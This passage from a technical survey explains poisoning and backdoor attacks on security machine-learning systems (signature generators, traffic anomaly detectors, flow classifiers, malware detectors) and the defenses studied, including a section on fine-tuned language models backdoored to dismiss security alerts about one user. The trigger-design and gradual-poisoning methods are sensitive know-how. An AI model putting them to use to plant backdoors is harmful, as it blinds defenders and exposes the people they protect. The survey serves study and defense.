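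A defender can keep fake worm connections out of the pool by running the vulnerable software and checking whether each connection takes control of it. This is slow, and it does not stop red herrings, because real worms contain them. Newsome and colleagues therefore recommend also identifying which bytes cause the exploit and ignoring the rest. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves lower bounds on how quickly any generator that only extracts patterns can find a correct signature when an adversary supplies the examples.

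### Making the signatures block innocent traffic

An allergy attack uses a signature generator to block legitimate traffic. Chung and Mok (2006) demonstrated one against Autograph in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. The attacker's machines first behave like scanners, so Autograph treats everything they send as suspicious. They then send many copies of text from an ordinary request, such as one for a company's home page. This text becomes the most common content in the suspicious pool, and Autograph produces a signature that blocks real visitors.

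The blacklist should prevent this, so Chung and Mok added the target requests and several related ones to it before they attacked. Autograph rejects a candidate signature only if it lies entirely within a blacklisted string, and the blacklist stored the requests as separate blocks. Fragments that started at random points could produce new blocks that straddled two of the old ones and so were not rejected. With two machines and three target web pages, the attack succeeded in at least 8 of 10 rounds at every setting where the fragments were long enough to form a signature. Many of the signatures would have blocked all web requests from Internet Explorer. The experiment used recorded attack traffic without the other scanning that a live system would see, but Chung and Mok expected more machines and more copies to overcome this noise.

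Another defense is to test each new signature on a collection of normal traffic. But an attacker can target requests that nobody has made yet. For example, news sites often include the date in a page's address, so a signature that matches next week's date blocks nothing today and passes the test. Chung and Mok later described two more advanced attacks that this test cannot stop.

They attribute the weakness to generating signatures without checking what the matched bytes do. By their analysis, a system called Vigilante avoids this weakness. Vigilante detects when incoming data takes control of a program, replays the attack in isolation, and identifies which properties of the data made it succeed. An ordinary web request does not take control of a program, so it cannot lead to a signature.

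### Poisoning a model of normal traffic

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, but an attacker can still influence what it learns as normal. One well-studied detector measures the traffic volume on every link of a large network at regular intervals. Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, for instance between day and night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions make up the normal subspace. The detector raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside it:

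$$\lVert (I - PP^{\top})(y - \mu) \rVert^2 > Q$$

Here $y$ is the list of link volumes, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and the columns of $P$ are the directions of the normal subspace. The matrix $I - PP^{\top}$ removes everything inside the subspace, leaving the residual. The alarm threshold is $Q$.

An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along a certain path can send varying amounts of junk traffic along the same path during training. This increases the variance in that direction, so PCA turns the normal subspace toward it. The later flood then lies mostly inside the subspace and leaves a small residual.

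In an example network with two links, traffic volume varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10 on link A and 2 on link B. A detector that keeps one direction to represent normal traffic aligns it with link A, so a flood that adds 20 units to both links leaves a residual of 20, all of it on link B. If an attacker adds junk traffic with a standard deviation of 7 to both links during training, the normal direction turns about 23 degrees toward the attack path, and the same flood leaves a residual of only 11. The poison also raises the standard deviation of ordinary residuals from 2 to 5.7, so a threshold based on the new training data would be higher. This attack works on real traffic as well as on a table of features, because anyone who controls a machine on the path can add to its volume.

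Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning of this detector in *Antidote*, using traffic from Abilene, a backbone network that connected US universities. They found that moderate amounts of added traffic could substantially increase the share of later attacks that the detector missed. Adding more junk when the path is already busy works better for the attacker than adding a constant amount, because it increases the variance more.

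A sudden increase in junk traffic might set off an alarm, so a "boiling frog" attacker starts with a little and adds slightly more each week. Because the detector retrains weekly, each new model treats the previous week's junk as normal and is less likely to flag the next increase. This takes longer than adding the junk all at once.

ANTIDOTE, the proposed defense, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their own median. Extreme values affect this deviation less than they affect variance. ANTIDOTE looks for directions in which this deviation is large, and it also replaces the method for setting the alarm threshold. Poisoning distorted the new detector much less than the original, but an attacker who affects enough of the measurements can still move a median.

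### The cost of moving a running mean

A simpler detector shows how the effort needed for gradual poisoning depends on the detector's memory. It stores the mean of past measurements, flags any new point farther than $r$ from that center, and adds accepted points to the mean. The attacker wants to move the center until the detector accepts an attack that is now far outside the boundary. The best poison point lies in the direction of that attack at distance $r$ from the center, where the detector still accepts it.

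Suppose the detector keeps every point forever and starts with $n$ clean ones. The first poison point moves the center by $r/(n+1)$, the second by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ poison points, the total shift is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{r}{n+k} \approx r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

To move the center by $5r$, the attacker needs $i = n(e^5 - 1)$ poison points, where $n$ is the number of clean points. With 1,000 clean points, that is about 147,000 poison points. Each further shift of $r$ multiplies the total number of points by about 2.7, so the number of poison points needed grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph analyzed this case in 2006.

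A detector with a fixed window of $n$ points discards one whenever it accepts another. If the discarded point is near the center on average, each poison point moves the center by about $r/n$, however many came before. A shift of $5r$ then takes about 5,000 points instead of 147,000. If the detector discards the oldest point first, the same shift takes only about 2,700 points, because the oldest points lie far behind the moving center.

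These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to finite windows and to attackers who control only part of the traffic. Suppose a share $\nu$ of new points is poison, and the rest are genuine and average zero, the original center. When the center has moved a distance $c$, the next point changes it on average by

$$\frac{\nu(c + r) + (1-\nu)\cdot 0 - c}{n} = \frac{\nu r - (1-\nu)c}{n}$$

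The center stops moving when this is zero, at $c = r\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move it only about $0.05r$, no matter how long the attack lasts. Reaching $5r$ would require more than 83% of the traffic. This limit holds only while the detector accepts genuine points. If the center moves so far that genuine traffic falls outside the boundary, that traffic no longer pulls the center back. However, the detector would then raise alarms about ordinary traffic, which gives the owner a chance to stop it from learning.

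### Adapting to change without accepting poison

Keeping all past data makes a detector harder to poison but slower to learn about genuine changes in traffic. If it has stored a million points when normal traffic shifts by half of $r$, it needs another million to move halfway to the new center, whereas a detector with a window of 1,000 completes the move in 1,000 points. The short window also makes the detector more vulnerable, because the update rule does not distinguish a new kind of legitimate traffic from gradual poisoning.

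Adaptive detectors still face this problem, as in NIST's example of industrial control systems, and more complex models of normal data do not remove it. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, studies attackers who add benign samples until the detector accepts a real attack. It estimates the minimum number of samples needed against three common methods: DBSCAN and LOF, which look for points in sparse regions, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. A detector's owner could compare this estimate with the amount of traffic an outsider can send between retraining runs to decide how much old data to keep.

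## Classifiers of network flows

Flow classifiers learn from traffic labeled as benign or malicious, unlike the detectors in the previous section, which learn without labels. The labels let them recognize known threats such as botnets, which are groups of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. Most research on poisoning these classifiers concerns backdoors, which let an attacker add a trigger to malicious traffic so that the classifier accepts it as benign.

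### From packets to table rows

Flow classifiers usually read summaries of network connections rather than the packets themselves. A monitoring tool such as Zeek groups the packets that two machines exchange into connections and writes a log entry for each connection. The entry lists the machines' addresses and ports (numbers that identify services such as web or mail), the protocol, the start time and duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, and whether the connection opened and closed normally.

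*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila et al., 2023) combines these entries into table rows. Each row covers one internal machine and one destination port during a 30-second window. It contains the number of connections of each type and the sum, minimum and maximum of their packets, bytes and durations.

Suppose a laptop makes three web connections in one window, sending 1,000, 4,000 and 15,000 bytes. Its row shows 3 connections and 20,000 bytes in total, with a minimum of 1,000 and a maximum of 15,000. Malware on the laptop could open a fourth connection and send 50,000 bytes, which would raise the count to 4, the total to 70,000 and the maximum to 50,000. Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot remove or alter existing traffic, so the attacker can raise counts, sums and maximums and lower minimums, but not the reverse.

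The added traffic must also follow the network's rules. Packets have a maximum size, many protocols use particular ports, and a TCP connection (the kind that carries most web traffic) opens only if the other machine replies. Each new connection changes several columns of the row, which produces the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

### Hiding a trigger in extra connections

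Severi and colleagues designed a clean-label backdoor attack within these limits. The attacker has a small sample of labeled traffic and controls software that can make connections in the victim's network. The attack has four main steps:

1. The attacker finds the features that most influence the classification, either by querying the victim's model with an explanation method called SHAP or by training a decision tree on the sample.
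2. For each of the top eight features, the attacker picks a value that is high for malicious traffic, usually the 95th percentile. Extra connections can raise most rows to such a value.
3. The attacker finds the real malicious row closest to those values, then a run of consecutive connections that produces them. These connections are the trigger. Copying a real run preserves the order of the connections and the links between them.
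4. The attacker's software makes the same connections during windows that the victim will label benign.

The trained classifier associates this pattern with benign traffic, so a botnet can escape detection by making the same connections alongside its malicious ones. The attack fails if the victim's labeling process detects the extra connections and labels those windows malicious.

The main experiment used CTU-13, a dataset that mixes traffic from a botnet called Neris with ordinary traffic from a university. The attack targeted a neural network and a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. With 0.1% of the training rows poisoned, the gradient boosting model classified up to 70% of botnet rows containing the trigger as benign. With 1% poisoned, the best method of choosing features reached 95%. On clean data, the F1 score, which combines the share of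 alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, changed by less than 0.037 on average.

The neural network was harder to attack. With at least 0.5% of rows poisoned, the full trigger succeeded about 70% of the time, and a version without the unnecessary connections succeeded about 40% of the time. A third version, which filled in the less important log fields with values typical of benign traffic, succeeded more than 70% of the time. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that this version fools the neural network even without poisoning. Much of its success may therefore be evasion rather than poisoning. It might also include TCP connections that could not occur on a real network.

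The attack also worked on botnet traffic from CIC-IDS 2018 and on ISCX 2016, a dataset of chat, video and file transfer traffic. In the ISCX experiments, the attacker disguised video as chat or file transfer, as an employee might do to use a banned application. The chat and video training set was so small that 0.1% of it would have been one row.

The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of features. In one test, the neural network learned from features that an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) extracted from blocks of 100 connections. Even with a trigger 50 connections long, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate and 63% of the time at 10%.

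### Finding poisoned rows by clustering

Poisoned rows are hard to find one at a time. Severi and colleagues trained a standard anomaly detector on clean traffic, and it could barely distinguish poisoned rows from clean ones. But all the poisoned rows contain the same trigger, so they resemble one another in the features the attacker chose, and the 2024 defense looks for this resemblance.

The defender picks the four most influential features and uses them to group the benign rows into clusters. An attacker who wants to stay hidden poisons few rows, so the defender assumes the largest cluster is clean. A model trained on that cluster and the malicious rows should make large errors on the poisoned clusters, because it has learned that their values indicate malicious traffic. The defender repeatedly adds the clusters with the smallest errors and retrains, stopping when the training set includes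 80% of the clusters. The defender then discards the remaining clusters or "patches" them by replacing their most important features with values from the accepted rows.

The table shows the results for the gradient boosting model on CTU-13, averaged over two ways of choosing the trigger features.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, discarding | F1, discarding | Attack success, patching | F1, patching |
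|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 86% | 0% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 95% | 11% | 93% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 2% | 86% | 0% | 87% | 9% | 93% |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 97% | 11% | 95% |

Discarding clusters stops the attack more reliably, but it also removes unusual benign traffic that the classifier needs to learn. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the defended model raised 2,100 false alarms per million benign rows (0.21%), while patching would have caused about 800.

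The defense needs no trusted clean data, which is expensive because experts have to check traffic by hand. An earlier method, Selective Amnesia, makes a neural network forget what it learned and then retrains it on clean data. With a clean set 5% as large as the training set, it lowered the attack's success rate only from about 65% to 30%. An attacker who knew about the clustering defense could choose some less influential features for the trigger to make the poisoned rows less likely to cluster together. Severi and colleagues expect this would also weaken the attack, but they did not test it.

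### Editing the flow table directly

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report successful attacks at far lower poisoning rates in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. They edited one or two features of flows in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and trained a neural network with five hidden layers. They report that poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or 10 rows per million, is enough to implant a backdoor.

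The detailed results for brute-force attacks, which try many passwords, suggest that a reliable backdoor takes somewhat more poisoned data. The trigger worked 28% of the time with 10 poisoned rows per million, 79% with 20 and 100% with 50. Even 50 per million is a tiny share, and accuracy on clean data barely changed.

Timing features made much better triggers than rate features. Editing the total time between packets, or the longest gap between them, gave nearly the maximum success at very low poisoning rates. Editing packets per second took many more poisoned rows. But when Spelter and colleagues edited two rate features together, success approached 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates they tested.

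An attacker can change the timing of real traffic by pausing between packets, but this also changes the flow's duration and packet rate. If a machine sends 10 packets over 2 seconds, the gaps between them total 2 seconds. Raising that total to 8 seconds would stretch the flow to 8 seconds and lower its rate from 5 packets per second to 1.25. Someone editing the table can change the total gap alone, which gives a row that no real flow could produce. Some of the most effective triggers also used the gaps between packets sent back by the other machine, which the sender may not control.

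The experiment therefore shows how few rows a neural network needs to learn a backdoor, but not that an attacker could create those rows by sending traffic. Impossible combinations might make the trigger easier to learn, because no clean row contains them. A defender could also find them easily with a consistency check.

Spelter and colleagues propose a defense that searches for the trigger after training. For each feature, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model classify most malicious flows as benign. This search alone is not enough, because clean models are also sensitive to some features. The rate of returning packets ranked only 21st in this search when it was the poisoned feature.

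The defender therefore uses distillation to train a second model of the same design on a small, trusted part of the data, then runs the same search on both models. The features whose results differ most are the suspected triggers. This comparison ranked the rate of returning packets first, and it also correctly identified flow duration in another test. When the trigger was the total gap between returning packets, that feature ranked second, slightly behind an unpoisoned feature.

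A defender who knows the trigger can remove the matching training rows and retrain. If the original data is unavailable, the defender can instead find the neurons that respond most to the trigger, set their weights to zero, and briefly retrain the model on clean data. Pruning lowered the attack's success on brute-force traffic from 100% to 1% at two poisoning rates. At 50 rows per million, the lowest rate at which the backdoor had always worked, 26% of triggered attacks still got through after pruning.

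### Triggers in raw packets

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) works with recorded packets instead of table rows. The victim's feature extractor calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic, such as the average size of packets from one address. The attacker adds bursts of packets to benign traffic to shift these statistics, then later adds similar bursts to malicious traffic. The attacker cannot choose labels and usually controls only one of the nine devices in the dataset. The victim gets its malicious traffic examples from a trusted source.

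Chathoth and Lee designed their packets to avoid the warnings that a wrong sequence number or a port already in use can cause in standard analysis software. This makes their attack more realistic than editing a table, but they still inserted the packets into recordings. Sometimes they inserted both a message and its reply, though on a live network another machine would have to send the reply.

With 2% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked between 78% and 98% of the time for seven of the eight individual attack types. It worked 39% of the time for the eighth, traffic from the Mirai botnet, perhaps because each device contributed few packets to that dataset. Longer bursts and shorter gaps between the added packets made the backdoor more effective.

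Chathoth and Lee compared the backdoor with flipping the labels of malicious training examples to benign. To make the classifier miss every attack, they had to change between 15% and 80% of the labels. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the backdoor's advantage, because label flipping had to reach 100% success while the backdoor did not. But label flipping is clearly inefficient here, since the attacker has to outweigh the correct examples instead of teaching the model a new pattern.

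They also tested activation clustering, a defense that groups inputs by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. It relies on triggered and ordinary inputs forming two separate groups. The data split more naturally into three groups than two, and when they forced it into two, both groups contained triggered attacks.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, also use clustering, but they group flows by how much each feature contributes to the network's answer. In a common type of neural network, a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so only some neurons are active for any given flow. The active ones connect the input features to the answer through what the researchers call active paths. For that flow, the whole network amounts to a weighted sum, in which the contribution of feature $j$ to the answer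 for flow $i$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is its weight in the sum. Flows with the trigger should form their own cluster because the same feature dominates the classifier's output for each of them.

The test used a dataset of about 1.9 million flows. The trigger was an unusual value of time-to-live, a counter in each packet that limits how many routers can forward it. Senders set this counter, so real traffic could contain the trigger. The researchers planted it in 1% of the flows, some benign and some malicious, and relabeled the malicious ones as benign. An attacker could do this by publishing a poisoned dataset.

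The backdoored network correctly identified only 5% of malicious flows with the trigger. Clustering separated these flows from most others and showed that time-to-live distinguished them. The researchers then deleted the connections that carried this feature's influence along the paths typical of triggered flows. Without retraining, the network identified 91% of malicious flows, with or without the trigger. The defense worked almost as well when the trigger used two features.

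The test was easy in some respects, because no clean flow in the dataset had the trigger value, so counting the values in that column would also have exposed it. The defender needs data that contains the trigger, and an analyst still has to decide whether a dominant feature is a backdoor or a legitimate sign of benign traffic.

### Detectors that store old examples

A neural network trained only on the newest attacks tends to forget older ones. One remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that the owner mixes into each round of training. A poisoned example in the buffer can therefore influence the model repeatedly.

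In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a detector in four stages on CICIDS2017, a dataset of benign traffic and seven kinds of attack. Without a buffer of stored training flows, the detector's final accuracy was 0.52%. Storing 1% of the flows from each class raised it to more than 99%.

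They then flipped every label in the buffer, and accuracy fell to 0.53%. They call this a 1% poisoning rate, but 1% is the size of the buffer, all of which was poisoned. The result is about as bad as having no buffer. The attack types from the last stage made up 0.52% of the test flows, so the detector misclassified almost every flow from the earlier stages.

Ariffin and colleagues included benign traffic only in the first stage of this experiment, a setup they consider unrealistic. When they included it in every stage, the detector without a buffer was still 77% accurate. A poisoned buffer might therefore do less damage in practice, but they did not test the attack with benign traffic in every stage.

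Ariffin and colleagues carried out a backdoor attack by altering the timing features of some stored flows and labeling them benign. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, and they report success rates of 95% to 100%. The rates are rough estimates, which they calculated by dividing the number of extra errors by the number of newly triggered flows. Three of the nine results exceeded 100%, partly because triggers from earlier stages were still in the test data.

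Both attacks require write access to the buffer, so the attacker must break into the victim's storage or labeling system. An attacker who can only send traffic would have less influence. If the buffer keeps a random 1% of flows, only about 1% of poisoned flows would enter it. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the buffer against tampering and regularly rechecking its labels and features, but did not test a defense.

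### Detectors trained across several sites

In federated learning, several sites train a shared detector without pooling their traffic. Each trains on its own data and sends model updates to a server, which combines them. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the training data for flipped labels or suspicious clusters.

The review *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) describes an attack by Nguyen and colleagues on a federated detector for household and industrial devices. The attacker gradually creates a backdoor by inserting small amounts of malicious traffic into the training data. *BRFID* (2026) studies a simpler attack, in which one site flips its labels to lower the share of attacks that the shared detector catches. An insider or a compromised supplier could do this without knowing anything about the other sites or how the server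 combines the updates.

Defenses for federated learning usually examine participants' model updates. *WeiDetect* (2025) tested a new defense of this kind with 15% of participants flipping labels. When those participants poisoned 10% of their samples, the shared detector kept an F1 score of 95.9% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On another dataset, existing defenses such as Krum, which favors updates that are close to one another, did about as well as the new one at lower poisoning rates.

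Rejecting unusual updates is riskier when the sites see different attacks. The *BRFID* experiment sends 60% of each attack type to one main site, so an honest site's update might look unusual only because that site has seen an attack the others rarely see. A server that rejected the update would lose what the site had learned.

### Language models that sort security alerts

Security teams also use language models to decide which alerts deserve attention. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) considers a team that downloads a fine-tuned model because it does well on a benchmark. In this scenario, whoever fine-tuned the model trained it to dismiss all alerts about one user.

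They tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and simple artificial alerts. The clean dataset had 850 benign alerts and 150 malicious ones. To poison it, they added 100 malicious alerts about the chosen user, all labeled benign, which made up 9% of the new total. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, both models dismissed every malicious alert about that user in a separate test. When fine-tuned on the clean data, Llama dismissed 20% of these alerts and Qwen dismissed 71%.

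The poisoned models may have learned to label every alert benign, although Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result a reliable backdoor. Both models were exactly 82.7% accurate on the ordinary validation alerts. Before fine-tuning, Qwen was 17.3% accurate on those alerts and never labeled the chosen user's alerts benign. If it was labeling every alert malicious, then 17.3% of the validation alerts were malicious, and a model that labeled every alert benign would be 82.7% accurate.

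A model that dismisses every alert would be useless, and a security team would probably notice. Testing the poisoned models on malicious alerts about other users would show whether they do this, but the paper does not report those results separately. The scores also make it less likely that a team would adopt the poisoned model for its performance, since Llama was 96% accurate after fine-tuning on clean data.

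## Malware detectors trained on shared samples

Antivirus companies train malware detectors on tens to hundreds of millions of labeled programs. They get many of these programs from threat-sharing services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. An attacker can therefore supply training examples by uploading programs, much as a spammer supplies them by sending email.

### How a shared file gets its label

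VirusTotal scans each upload with about 70 antivirus engines and reports how many flag it. Companies and researchers turn this count into a label. In EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it.

Antivirus engines label the uploaded files, so an attacker cannot choose the labels. If the attacker uploads ordinary malware, the engines will probably flag it, and the detector will learn the correct label. An attacker can plant a backdoor more easily by uploading harmless programs that contain a trigger, because the engines correctly label them benign. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware so that the detector will classify it as benign.

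Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, developed this clean-label backdoor, which some of them later adapted to network flows. Preparing it takes more computation than evasion, but one successful backdoor can hide many different malicious programs.

### Choosing a trigger with SHAP

The attacker needs to know which features influence the detector's answer. SHAP, an explanation method based on game theory, divides the detector's score for a file among the file's features:

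$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for file $x$ before the detector converts it to a probability, $\phi_0$ is the average score, and $M$ is the number of features. The SHAP value $\phi_j(x)$ is feature $j$'s contribution to that score. A positive value pushes the answer toward "malicious" and a negative one toward "benign".

Features can interact, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose compressed code alone raises a file's score by 2, network access alone doesn't change it, and the two together raise it by 4. If compressed code is added first, it contributes 2 and network access contributes the other 2. If network access is added first, it contributes 0 and compressed code contributes 4. The SHAP values are the averages, 3 for compressed code and 1 for network access.

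The attacker finds the most influential features by adding up the sizes of these values over many files, and must then choose a value for each feature. Suppose 6,000 poisoned benign files share a value that appears in only 20 genuine files, half of them malicious. Then 99.8% of the training files with that value are benign. If the value appears in 20,000 genuine files, again half malicious, the share is only 62%. A rare value therefore gives the attacker more influence over the detector, but it also makes the poisoned files stand out.

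Severi and colleagues tried three ways of choosing values:

- The rarest value of each influential feature.
- Common values that have little effect on the detector's answer.
- A combination that already occurs in benign files. The attacker picks the feature that points most strongly to "benign" and a common benign value for it, discards every file without that value, and repeats the search on the rest.

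The last method can find combinations of up to 32 features that hundreds or thousands of genuine files share. When the attacker chooses each value separately, usually no genuine file matches the combination once it includes three or four features.

### Backdoors in EMBER

The EMBER dataset describes each program with 2,351 features and has 600,000 labeled training files, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues attacked a LightGBM gradient boosting model and a neural network. Poisoning 1% of the training set took 6,000 benign files. The table shows how much malware containing the trigger the poisoned detectors still caught, counting only malware that a clean detector had caught.

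| Trigger values | LightGBM, 8 features | LightGBM, 16 features | Neural network, 16 features | Neural network, 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 15% | 0.2% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Common, with little effect | 2.8% | 0.02% | 37% | 1.7% |
| Combination found in benign files | 24% | 0.06% | 11% | 0.8% |

Against LightGBM, making a small trigger blend in with benign files weakened the attack. Attacks on the neural network needed larger triggers, and the blended trigger worked best there. Adding more poison could also weaken the attack. With a 16-feature trigger made of common values, the neural network detected 21% of triggered malware at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 54% at 2%. Accuracy on clean files barely changed in any of these experiments.

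An attacker could also design the trigger without access to the victim's model. A 16-feature trigger designed on the neural network lowered LightGBM's detection of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. In another test, an attacker with only 20% of the training data did nearly as well as one with all of it.

### What an attacker can edit in a real program

These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to a chosen value, but most of EMBER's features come from hashing. For example, a hash function assigns each string in a program to one of a fixed number of buckets, and the detector receives the bucket counts. Editing a program to produce chosen counts is very hard. Excluding the hashed features left only 35.

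Some of those features depended on each other. For instance, adding a writable section to a program also increases its total number of sections. Severi and colleagues removed features that would conflict, which left 17.

Severi and colleagues describe the resulting loss of effectiveness as slight, but it was large in the runs they used to test defenses. With 1% poison, LightGBM still caught 56% to 59% of triggered malware when the attacker chose each value separately, and 83% when the trigger blended in, whereas triggers of 16 unrestricted features had brought detection close to zero. They report that doubling the poison to 2% largely made up for the loss on LightGBM. An attacker who used a surrogate model and only the 17 features reduced detection to about 55% on LightGBM and 57% on the neural network.

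The researchers also built a tool that adds the trigger to real programs. It succeeded on 75 of 100 benign programs, all of which kept their benign label. Only 47 of 100 malicious programs still behaved maliciously after the tool added the LightGBM trigger. Most failures occurred because the program was already larger than the file size the trigger required.

The attack also worked on other kinds of files. One test used Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDFs, half of them malicious. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught on average only 21% of the malicious PDFs that contained the trigger. Results varied widely at lower poisoning rates, probably because the dataset was small and the editing software could not modify every file correctly.

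The Drebin dataset contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign Android apps, represented using more than 545,000 yes-or-no features. To keep the apps working, Severi and colleagues only added entries to the list of permissions and hardware that each app requests. With 2% of the training data poisoned, a linear classifier caught 43% of malware carrying the trigger.

### Finding the poisoned files

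Severi and colleagues tested three ways of removing poison before training. The best was Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags files that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker had chosen each value separately, and detection of triggered malware returned to more than 99%. It also discarded about 4% to 5% of the genuine benign files, or between 11,000 and 15,400 files.

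Isolation Forest worked only when the defender restricted it to the 32 most important features. On the full set, it found about 1% of the poison. It also failed against triggers that blended in, finding 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files in the LightGBM experiment. But that attack let only 17% of triggered malware through in the first place, so at this stage the attacker had to choose between a fairly effective backdoor and one that was hard to remove.

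### Which benign files should carry the trigger

Later research made this choice easier for the attacker by using different benign files. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss corrects a detector's score for a file in proportion to $p - y$, where $p$ is the probability of malware the detector assigns and $y$ is 0 for a benign label. If a poisoned file looks benign and $p$ is 0.02, the correction is tiny, so the detector learns little about the trigger. If the file looks malicious and $p$ is 0.85, the correction is more than 40 times as large.

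In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) compared random benign files with benign files that resembled malware. They used LightGBM, a 1% poisoning rate, and the 2024 version of EMBER. The table shows the attack success rate and the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest detected.

| Trigger values | Success, random benign files | Success, malware-like benign files | Poison found in malware-like files |
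|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Combination found in benign files | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| Values with little effect that occur together | 11% | 99% | 10% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 10% | 93% | 29% |

A trigger made of the rarest values was powerful, but the defender could remove all the poison. A trigger made of values that tend to occur together was just as effective, and the defense left 90% of the poison in place. Utomo and colleagues do not report attack success after removing the detected files, so the table does not show how well the remaining poison would work. They also edited only feature data, not actual programs. They chose 19 trigger features that can be edited, but real programs might not allow every combination of values.

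An attacker may not have enough benign files that resemble malware. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates them by reversing an evasion attack, adding bytes to a benign program until the detector scores it as malicious. It starts with random bytes, queries the detector, keeps the most effective changes and combines them. It puts the bytes in parts of the file that should not affect how the program runs, and puts the trigger elsewhere.

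The target was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. A company would typically train such a model once, then fine-tune it on new files. With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the trigger alone succeeded 5% of the time, averaged over five runs. RAMP raised this to 65% or 73%, depending on where it put the added bytes. The success rate above 90% in the paper's summary comes from stronger individual runs. On a newer version of MalConv, success averaged only 14% at the same poisoning rate.

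The attack needs antivirus engines to label the files benign, but files that look malicious to one detector might also look malicious to those engines. To test this, Xin and colleagues uploaded 100 files of each type to VirusTotal. Each file was flagged by an average of about 0.5 engines, and only 1% of files were flagged by five or more. When the added bytes came from real malware instead, 97% of files were flagged by at least five engines. The researchers checked that the modified programs were still valid Windows files, but they did not run them.

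One of the three defenses they tested was fine-pruning, which removes neurons that respond weakly to clean files and then retrains the model. In one run on MalConv, it lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 95% to 89%. Another defense looks for poison among the examples that a model learns most easily. It found none of the 320 poisoned files, because RAMP had made them hard to learn, and it lowered the model's accuracy on clean files from 99% to 56%.

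### Protecting only one malware family

A malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware, and a backdoor that does so is easier to detect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, designed a trigger that works only for one malware family. Programs in a family share many features, so the detector can learn to answer "benign" when it sees those features together with the trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger $m$ that minimizes

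$$\lambda_1 \ell(T{+}m, \text{benign}) + \lambda_2 \ell(R{+}m, \text{malicious}) + \lambda_3 \ell(B{+}m, \text{benign}) + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

- $T$ is the attacker's own malware, $R$ is all other malware, and $B$ is benign software. $T{+}m$ means the attacker's malware with the trigger added.
- $\ell$ is the loss of a surrogate model when the desired answer is the one shown.
- $\lVert m \rVert_1$ counts the features in the trigger, which keeps it small.
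- The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set the importance of each term. The researchers gave the attacker's own malware five times the weight of other malware.

The trigger and the surrogate model depend on each other, so the attacker updates them in turn.

The experiments used 149,534 Android apps and a neural network. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set took about 100 benign apps. For the Mobisec family, the trigger hid 98% of Mobisec malware and 23% of other malware. For Leadbolt, the figures were 93% and 9%. The attack was less selective for Cussul because that family shares many features with others. It hid 92% of Cussul malware and 66% of other malware.

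Yang and colleagues built the trigger into working apps by transplanting code from benign apps. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the detector's 10,000 features and chose the pieces with the fewest side effects on other features. The resulting triggers hid 93% of Mobisec malware and 79% of Leadbolt malware.

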